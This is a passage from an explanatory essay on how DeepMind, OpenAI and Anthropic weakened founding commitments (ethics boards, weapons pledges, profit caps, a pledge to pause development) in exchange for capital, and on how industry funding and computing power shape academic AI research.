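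DeepMind and the hospital made the original mistake with the records, and neither Google nor advertising caused it. The panel closed because DeepMind's owner was merging two health teams, as companies of every kind do. Advertising mattered mainly because it made people afraid. Patients were bound to worry more about a hospital app from a company that made its money from personal data than about the same app from a university.

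### The weapons promise

In 2017 Google, rather than DeepMind, began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against it and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot. Google let the contract lapse. In June 2018 it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. A month later all three DeepMind founders signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human deciding. DeepMind itself and Jeff Dean of Google Brain also signed.

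Google removed the list in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which gave global competition for AI leadership as the reason, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that "Our values and our intent has not changed" and that the benefits of any military use would have to substantially outweigh the risks.

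Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who later resigned, objects that Hassabis's promise to decide each case when it came up is no longer a principle. In his view, a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Turner's argument is stronger, because anyone could check, at least roughly, whether Google was building weapons, but only Google can check whether it thinks the benefits outweigh the harm.

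In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototype military AI tools, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on documents that The Intercept sued to obtain. Google amended its contract on 27 April 2026 to cover classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose" and that Google has no veto.

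Under the agreement, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But lawyers told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, also read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful uses. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee about surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

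Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), describes trying to stop the deal. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms, which included a review body to check that Google complied. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They referred him to their own staff, who liked it but expected a reply to take months, and he never got a decision. This is one man's account of a campaign he lost, and he admits that the Pentagon might have rejected his proposal anyway. He also credits Google with dropping out of the bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

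More people left in October 2026. Sofia Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said she resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, also resigned. He told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report. Google replied that it reviewed all such contracts in the same way and followed its AI principles. In April, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, had told staff that the company "proudly" worked with the military, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*.

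Classified work for the Pentagon is military use on any reading, so the 2014 condition no longer holds. It's less clear whether the founders have broken the 2018 pledge, which covered only autonomous weapons. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the contract told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too big and slow to run on a drone. Turner thinks that supplying the best AI available to a military that wants such weapons, with no power to refuse, amounts to support. That's a reasonable view, but someone who signed the pledge could honestly disagree.

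Google withheld the ethics board and closed the health panel, but a founder, Hassabis, put his own name to the removal of the weapons promise. He has a case for removing it. TechSpot reports his view that it makes sense to support democratically elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and many people who opposed military AI in 2014 have changed their minds since Russia invaded Ukraine. But then he should be honest that he changed his mind too. Instead he said in an interview, which Turner quotes in Transformer, that "nothing's changed about our principles".

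Fear is a better explanation for the contract than advertising or the fees. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop using its products. Advertising is hard to blame, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all agreed to similar terms and none of them makes most of its money from advertising. The fees can't have been much of a temptation either, at least at first, since Alphabet took in $200 million about every four hours in 2025.

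Advertising may still have played an indirect part. Before the deal, Turner wrote a memo predicting that Google would give in, partly because of its other government contracts and partly because of its antitrust cases. Those cases are about Google's dominance in search and advertising technology, and federal judges ruled against it in 2024 and 2025. A company waiting to hear what the Justice Department wants done with its main business has a good reason not to annoy the government. But there is no direct evidence that this affected the decision, and companies without such cases also signed.

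### What the sale paid for

DeepMind gained a lot in return, including the use of chips that Google had designed for AI and that no outside company could then buy or rent. Its program AlphaGo ran on these chips in March 2016 when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Many experts had expected such a win to take another ten years. An independent DeepMind might have done it with ordinary hardware, but probably later.

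AlphaFold is the stronger argument for the sale. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could. In 2022 DeepMind released free predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and biologists have benefited from them.

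DeepMind could have done AlphaFold's final training run without Google's computers. It said in 2020 that the run had used the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks, which was modest even then. Google contributed more by paying a large team through the years of losses. A university laboratory led by David Baker, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and Jumper, came close to AlphaFold's accuracy in 2021 with far fewer people. But Baker's group had already seen DeepMind present its results, so it knew roughly what a solution looked like, which made the problem much easier.

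The sale probably brought these results forward by some years. Hassabis told Stanford GSB (2026) that the broad plan for DeepMind had gone "unbelievably well", and on the science it's hard to disagree. But hardly any of this required Google to drop its commitments on ethics oversight and weapons. AlphaFold would have worked just as well with an ethics board, and in 2020 Google was still promising not to build weapons. The founders got the science by giving up control of the company, so they had no way to stop Google when it later wanted something different.

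### A board or a seat at the table

Hassabis has concluded that safety doesn't depend on governance structures. A governance board, in words Turner quotes, "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Hassabis now relies more on trust between the people involved and on being present when they make decisions.

His own experience partly supports him. He only ever got one ethics board, which met once, with a future competitor in the room. In 2023 OpenAI's board, which had the legal power DeepMind's founders had wanted for theirs, dismissed Altman and reinstated him within five days. Even a clever legal structure can't stop board members from being badly informed or frightened.

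Turner replies that an insider faces the same pressure with worse incentives, since he owns shares in the company and has to work with his colleagues the next morning. He adds that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after Pichai had turned down the alternative. That conclusion was convenient, which is a reason to be suspicious of it, though Hassabis could still be right. The Pentagon deal was a fair test of his view. Hassabis ran Google's AI laboratory at the time, and the contract has no binding limit on the uses that DeepMind's founders had ruled out. He may have privately prevented something worse, but it is difficult to think of terms that would have been much worse.

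Suleyman took a different lesson from the same failure. He left Google in 2022, and in *The Coming Wave* (2023) he argues that companies should still look for structures that combine profit with a social purpose, although he found this extremely hard in practice. He set up his next company, Inflection AI, as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This structure did not stop Microsoft from hiring him and most of his staff in March 2024 and paying Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Google reportedly paid nearly the same amount for DeepMind.

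The founders largely saw this coming, or they wouldn't have asked for the conditions. Selling to Google was a defensible choice in 2014, because Facebook had refused them an independent board and carrying on alone wasn't a very good alternative either. But they were naive to think Google's promise would hold when only Google could enforce it.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory day to day and answers to Pichai. Dean left Google at the same time to start a public benefit corporation, saying that outside a public company he could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is one of the new corporation's founding investors and will supply its computing power.

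## Did founders who did without advertising make the same trade?

OpenAI sold no advertisements until February 2026, and Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021, has never sold any. Both companies gave up important commitments. If these were the same sorts of commitment that DeepMind's founders gave up, the need for capital explains the trade better than advertising does. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Google's advertising profits helped determine how much money it takes to compete in AI and later funded part of Anthropic.

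### Why OpenAI wanted billions

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. A month earlier, Altman had proposed to Musk that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better. OpenAI (2024) selected and published this exchange and many later emails to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk.

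By 2017 the founders had a better idea of how much computing power they needed. That July Sutskever, the chief scientist, estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips most AI researchers used. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, for no more than about $18 million over the next year, and he thought AGI might eventually take nearly $10 billion of hardware. Google had paid for its processors with search advertising profits, so advertising was already affecting OpenAI years before the company sold ads itself.

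Donors were not offering that much money. Musk gave $38 million over several years, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The founders agreed that a for-profit company would raise more, but Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever objected in a September 2017 email that he might end up with absolute control of AGI. They also admitted in it that they had let "the idea of financial return" a few years later drive their decisions. They had kept quiet about control because they thought their own shares were good enough. Musk broke off the talks the same day and left the board in February 2018.

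Musk's lawyers later relied heavily on Brockman's private journal. In November 2017 he wrote that he couldn't say he was committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (by "b-corp" he meant a public benefit corporation). He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer passages and replied that Brockman and Sutskever were considering Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit, and never accepted it. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of lying to Musk, but it doesn't help much with the promise to the public, who had read the 2015 announcement and didn't know about the founders' doubts.

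OpenAI's need for money was also less urgent than it sounded. Brockman estimated in his journal that it needed no more than $150 million for 2018, and he wrote that more money wouldn't make it move any faster at that point. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk replied nine days later that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI could probably have continued for a while as a very good nonprofit research group, but it could hardly have matched Google.

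### The profit cap

OpenAI (2019) announced its compromise that March. A new "capped-profit" company would raise the money, under the control of the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came before their financial stakes, and only directors without stakes could vote when the two conflicted. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in:

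$$\text{investor's return} = \min(\text{return on the stake},\ 100 \times \text{investment}).$$

The nonprofit would own everything above that. In TechCrunch's example, the cap for someone who invested $10 million would take effect at $1 billion. If that stake returned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it returned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. The cap therefore cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became one of the best investments in history, which it might if it really built AGI.

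OpenAI negotiated separate caps with later investors, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. With a cap of six times, for example, a $10 million investment could return no more than $60 million. Press reports in 2023 said the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI did not confirm. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years and be 38 times as high after twenty, so the caps would have restrained investors less each year even if OpenAI had kept them.

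In March 2019 OpenAI said it was working only on new technology and not on commercial products. In July Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, and OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling anything it developed short of AGI. OpenAI refused to tell Fortune what the cap on Microsoft's returns was. Brockman saw no contradiction between the March statement and the deal, because OpenAI could refuse to license a technology if doing so went against the mission. The contract did allow that, but licensing was supposed to pay for the research, so every refusal would have reduced the computing power OpenAI could buy. By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion.

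### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman because, according to OpenAI (2023), he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever, one of the four directors who dismissed him, had described a "consistent pattern of lying" in a memo to the board, as he confirmed in court in 2026 (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Altman told the same court that he was honest.

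*Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) reported that almost the whole staff, about 770 people, warned in a letter that they would leave if the board did not bring Altman back. Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. The board discussed a merger with Anthropic, but it did not happen. Sutskever then signed the employees' letter too, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats. Two years later, Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

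Altman's dismissal was only partly a fight between safety and money. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the affair, found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings come from a summary that OpenAI published, as the new board, which had commissioned the review, never released it in full. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave a similar account of the cause in her testimony, citing doubts about his honesty and his resistance to oversight by the board.

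Money mattered more to the outcome. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone stay and work for his successor. The employees had signed papers putting the mission ahead of their shares, but in their view it was the board that was endangering the mission. They may have believed this sincerely, but it also protected their shares.

### What the foundation kept

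OpenAI next proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in October 2025 they agreed to a compromise with the company. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft's at about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest.

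On paper, OpenAI's foundation kept considerable power. It alone appoints and removes the corporation's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security.

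The foundation's board and the company's started out almost identical, which weakens the foundation's control. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's, so the other directors would have had to dismiss themselves to replace the company's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is arguably an exception, though not an encouraging one.

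The foundation also lost the caps on investors' profits. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, defends the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) by arguing that the foundation now has more to spend whenever the company does well. The foundation planned to start with $25 billion for health and making society more resilient to AI. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the foundation is probably better off, because under the old rules investors could have taken most of the profits before reaching their caps.

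The nonprofit is much worse off without the caps if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders talked about. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* uses assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek under which AGI would make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, almost all of that would have gone to the nonprofit. Its 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before any extra shares it may receive. The exact figures are unreliable, but the founders had designed the caps for success on this scale, and they gave them up once investors had begun to think it might happen.

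OpenAI's experience suggests that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment was a real obstacle to raising money, though Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that it wasn't. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many investors had declined to take part because of the nonprofit's role, and the 2025 deal lifted long-standing limits on how it could raise capital, according to Fortune (2025). The obstacle mattered because OpenAI wanted to spend more than $100 billion by 2029. Its leaders didn't regard raising less and growing more slowly as an acceptable alternative.

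No court has decided whether any of this broke the original promise. Musk sued in 2024, and in May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had waited too long. The judge agreed, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). He was an awkward plaintiff, since in 2017 he had wanted to own most of a for-profit OpenAI himself.

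### Anthropic's investors

Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI. He, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left because they wanted a company more focused on safety, and they founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Amodei told Kahn (2025), "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money." Anthropic ended up making most of its money by selling AI to businesses and programmers.

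By early 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion. Google made nearly all its profit from advertising, and Amazon, which earns more from cloud computing, sold $56 billion of advertisements in 2024. Some of Anthropic's capital therefore came from advertising. But Google's shares gave it no votes or board seat, and Anthropic had no advertisers as customers, so it had little reason to keep people talking to its chatbot, Claude, for longer than they needed. A company's customers probably affect its products more than the source of its investors' money does.

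Seeking money from the Gulf states was harder to reconcile with what Amodei had said. He had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly to stop authoritarian governments from overpowering them. Anthropic had also turned down Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar. In July 2025 Amodei wrote to staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". He added that it was hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

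Amodei wanted the investment to be purely financial, and he remained opposed to building the largest data centres in the Gulf, where a government could seize them. He also saw that investors who might fund the next round would have some soft power over the company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026.

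Amodei has come closer than any of the other founders to describing a Mephistophelean bargain while making one. He named the gain, the downside and the people who would benefit, and he admitted that he didn't like it. But Anthropic broke no commitment here, by the standard that applies to Altman's remark about advertising. It had expressed a view about authoritarian governments and refused one of them, but it had not promised to refuse them all.

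### The promise to pause

Anthropic broke with a clear promise on safety. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied each level of dangerous ability in a model to a set of safeguards. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training or hold back the model until they were. The policy gave outsiders something to check, and Anthropic relied heavily on it to explain why people should trust the company.

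Anthropic weakened the policy in stages. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it narrowed the security standard the model had to meet to exclude theft by employees who already had access to the systems running the model. In February 2026 it replaced the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Under the new version, it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

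Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody. Anthropic added that the science of testing models for danger was less exact than it had hoped, and that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. These are serious points, and earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a rival pressed on without them. But the promise was supposed to withstand competition, and in 2023 Anthropic already knew that it had competitors and that stopping would be expensive.

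This is the same kind of change as Google's removal of its weapons list, and Turner's criticism of Google applies here too. Anthropic didn't depend on advertising as Google's owner did, yet both gave competition as a reason.

### A refusal and a share offering

Anthropic kept a different promise in the same week. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. These limits were narrower than the one DeepMind's founders set in 2014, which ruled out military work in general. Anthropic had never ruled that out, and the armed forces were already using Claude on classified networks.

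In response to the refusal, the government told its agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company's finance chief told a court that this could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, which implies that the means a company might use to enforce its limits can count against it.

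Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest offering on record, about $81 billion, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The offering makes the company less dependent on Google, Amazon and the Gulf. It also brings in shareholders who can sell as soon as growth slows, although a trust with no financial stake can still appoint most of the directors.

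The four-part test gives these answers for the two companies:

| | OpenAI before 2026 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did it promise? | Research free of any need for profit; later, a cap on investors' returns | A pause if safeguards fell behind; no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons |
| What did it gain? | $13 billion from Microsoft by 2023, and much more later | Billions from Amazon, Google and the Gulf, and a place among the leading laboratories |
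| What did it give up? | The non-commercial research plan and the profit caps | The promise to pause, but not its limits on Pentagon use |
| Could it foresee the price, or do otherwise? | The founders discussed the danger in 2017 and could have grown more slowly | Amodei described the cost of Gulf money himself; the company could have kept its rule and risked falling behind |

### The case for being at the frontier

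OpenAI and Anthropic justify most of these choices with the same argument. OpenAI's 2018 charter said the company had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic gave a fuller version in 2023, assuming that other companies would build powerful AI whether or not a cautious one took part. It argued that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to those models, which are very expensive to train. It also argued that governments and rivals take more notice of a leading laboratory than of one that has fallen behind.

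Some evidence supports the last point. Within eight months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. But rivals also influenced Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause partly because they weren't slowing down.

The argument can excuse almost any compromise. If a laboratory does good only while it is at the frontier, whatever keeps it there seems worth doing, including taking autocrats' money or dropping the rule that made the laboratory cautious. Each new laboratory also adds to the race it was meant to make safer. OpenAI's founders feared what DeepMind might do with AGI, and Anthropic's founders were unhappy with OpenAI's direction. Brockman understood the danger in January 2018, when he told Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

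Anthropic can reply that the race would have gone on without it. That is probably true, since Anthropic held back its chatbot in 2022 and ChatGPT came out first. The reply is less convincing from OpenAI, because it released ChatGPT.

Founders may also overestimate how much they need each compromise. Anthropic gave up government business to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons, and nine months later it was still at the frontier and could easily sell its shares. That doesn't prove it could have refused the Gulf's money or kept its promise to pause, since a pause might have hurt it far more than losing one angry customer. But Amodei had only his own forecast to go on when he decided that the money was necessary, and a chief executive who badly wants to stay in the race is not the best judge of whether he needs the money.

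## Does company money change what AI researchers study?

Founders make the promises, but thousands of researchers, many of them at universities, choose which questions to study. Company money can influence those choices in several ways. A company can offer grants for some topics and not others, and professors with students to pay tend to move towards the funded topics. It can lend computing power and data, which makes some experiments possible and others not worth trying. It can hire professors who would otherwise have taught students. Inside the company, managers assign projects and decide which papers may be published. Researchers can also drop an idea because they expect trouble, and outsiders can hardly ever detect this self-censorship. Colleagues of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had an obvious reason to expect trouble after the two ethics researchers lost their jobs at Google.

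### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a committee to fund research. Over the decades, the committee gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars and funded plenty of good work, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. The people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous but were willing to fund research on whether pet birds cause lung cancer.

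Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer-science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from 14 technology companies. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, 52% of whom had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. Among the 33 who had published on AI ethics, the share was 58%.

The share for all AI professors was also 58% (48 of 83), so the companies were funding AI in general, with no sign that they were singling out ethicists. In the same study, 97% of the ethicists had some financial link to these companies, which is more alarming, but that figure includes internships and doctoral fellowships from long ago.

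The comparison with tobacco is weakest on motive. Historians know why the tobacco companies paid because lawsuits exposed their internal documents. Nobody has similar documents about technology companies' grants, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence academics. But they argue that money can bias research even without that intention. Medicine offers some support for this, as a 2017 Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. Google made a similar argument when it questioned a campaign group's research on Google because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group.

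### Who has the computers

A company can also change research without giving academics any money. In a 2023 article in Science, which MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how people, computing power and results had moved to companies:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
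| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time that companies, alone or with universities, led on 20 standard tests | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (from 2020) |

Companies still build far more notable AI models than universities do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies built 87 and universities alone built one. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. Outsiders can test how most of these models behave, but without that code they cannot repeat the training with one thing changed to find out why.

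Ahmed told the Financial Times, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, that many researchers his team spoke to had given up certain lines of work because they could not match companies' computers and engineers. This is probably the most convincing evidence that company wealth changes what academics study, which can happen without anyone at a company wanting it. The evidence has limits, though. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, did about as well on several tests as xAI's Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger.

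Companies are much less dominant in published research. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) checked the funders listed for 49,811 papers from ten top AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022. Olson's claim to Keen On America that the academic field of AI is "completely funded by big tech" is therefore a large exaggeration. The company figures are a lower bound, because they come mostly from acknowledgements, and company employees have no need to acknowledge their employer for their salaries. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences, which was missing from the database.

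Companies have a larger share of AI research when measured by authors instead of funders, but that share has hardly grown lately. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, classified about 127,000 AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2021 to 2025. They could not identify the institutions behind many of the papers, so they checked 50 of those by hand for each year. If those samples are representative, about 35% of all the papers had a company author in 2021 and about 36% in 2025, while the yearly number of papers more than tripled.

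Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of company-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with no listed funder. This could mean that companies set the research agenda, since other researchers follow the papers they cite. But companies can also afford to pick the strongest researchers and give them the best computers, and people would cite that work whoever paid for it.

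### Performance and surveillance

In a study published in 2022, Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 of the most-cited papers from NeurIPS and another leading conference, ICML, and marked each sentence that appealed to a value such as accuracy or fairness. The most common value was performance, which appeared in 87% of the papers according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites an early version of the study. Only 15% explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm. The share of papers with a company author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

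Academics without company ties also wanted their systems to perform well, so these findings don't show that company money is to blame. Showing that would require evidence that company papers mention performance more, or harm less, than comparable university papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended this kind of analysis to many more papers but left any link with funding for future work. The older sample also ends just before NeurIPS started asking authors, in 2020, to discuss the wider effects of their research.

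Research on computer vision, which teaches machines to interpret images, is closer to the worry about personal data. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues searched for words associated with surveillance in patents that cited papers from the field's main conference between 1990 and 2020 (*The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, 2023; published in Nature in 2025). Among papers cited in any patent, the share cited in at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% for 1990s papers to 79% for 2010s papers. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, while the number cited only in other patents stayed fairly stable.

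Kalluri and colleagues also closely read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents. In the published version, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, according to Nature Asia (2025). Some called people "objects", so a reader searching the text for mentions of humans would miss them.

"Surveillance" has a broad meaning here that includes counting shoppers and analysing pictures of offices. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, limits the term to algorithms, such as facial recognition, that could be used to watch individuals or groups. It adds that many of these algorithms have harmless commercial uses, such as tagging people in photos.

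Even on the broad definition, the pattern isn't limited to companies. At 74% of the institutions with enough papers to count, including universities, most of the papers cited in patents were cited in surveillance patents. Computer vision began partly as military research on identifying targets. Half of the 1990s papers cited in patents were already cited in surveillance patents, and Google did not launch AdWords until October 2000, so advertising companies may have sped up the trend but can't have started it.

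### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Companies may fund people who already agree with them. Suppose that of 40 academics who work on AI ethics, 20 favour technical fixes and 20 want stricter laws. A company funds 15 from the first group and 5 from the second. Anyone who later surveys all 40 will find that 75% of the funded academics favour technical fixes, compared with 25% of the unfunded ones, even though the money changed nobody's mind.

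Companies still influence the field by choosing whom to fund. Academics with company grants can take on more students and run bigger projects, and some of those students will become professors. In ten years the field could lean much further towards technical fixes even if no researcher had changed their work for money. So the critics could be right about where research is heading but wrong to suggest that academics have compromised themselves.

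In 2020 Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos compared AI researchers at companies and universities. Those at companies specialised more in deep learning, the data-intensive methods behind today's chatbots, and did less on ethics and on uses such as health care. But this may be because people who already like deep learning choose to work at companies, which have more computing power. A better test would follow academics who narrowly won a company grant and others who narrowly missed one, and see whether their topics diverged, but none of these studies did that.

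They also provide little evidence about advertising. The 14 companies on Abdalla and Abdalla's list include Nvidia, Intel, IBM and Samsung, which sell chips, computers or phones. Only Google and Facebook clearly depended on advertising. If advertising money had its own effect, it might show up in research on web search, the field closest to Google's main business. In Gnewuch and Ruas's sample, the two conferences on the web and search supplied about 5% of the papers but only 3% of the company-funded ones. This is weak evidence, since companies may keep that work private, but it doesn't support the claim that advertising money has its own effect.

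### Permission to publish

Employees' accounts give more direct evidence, because they describe managers stopping or delaying particular kinds of work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive work on generative AI. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

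A current researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and had changed its rules to protect its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed recipe for a more capable model also helps people who would use it carelessly. But this reason doesn't justify withholding an unflattering comparison of Google's own models.

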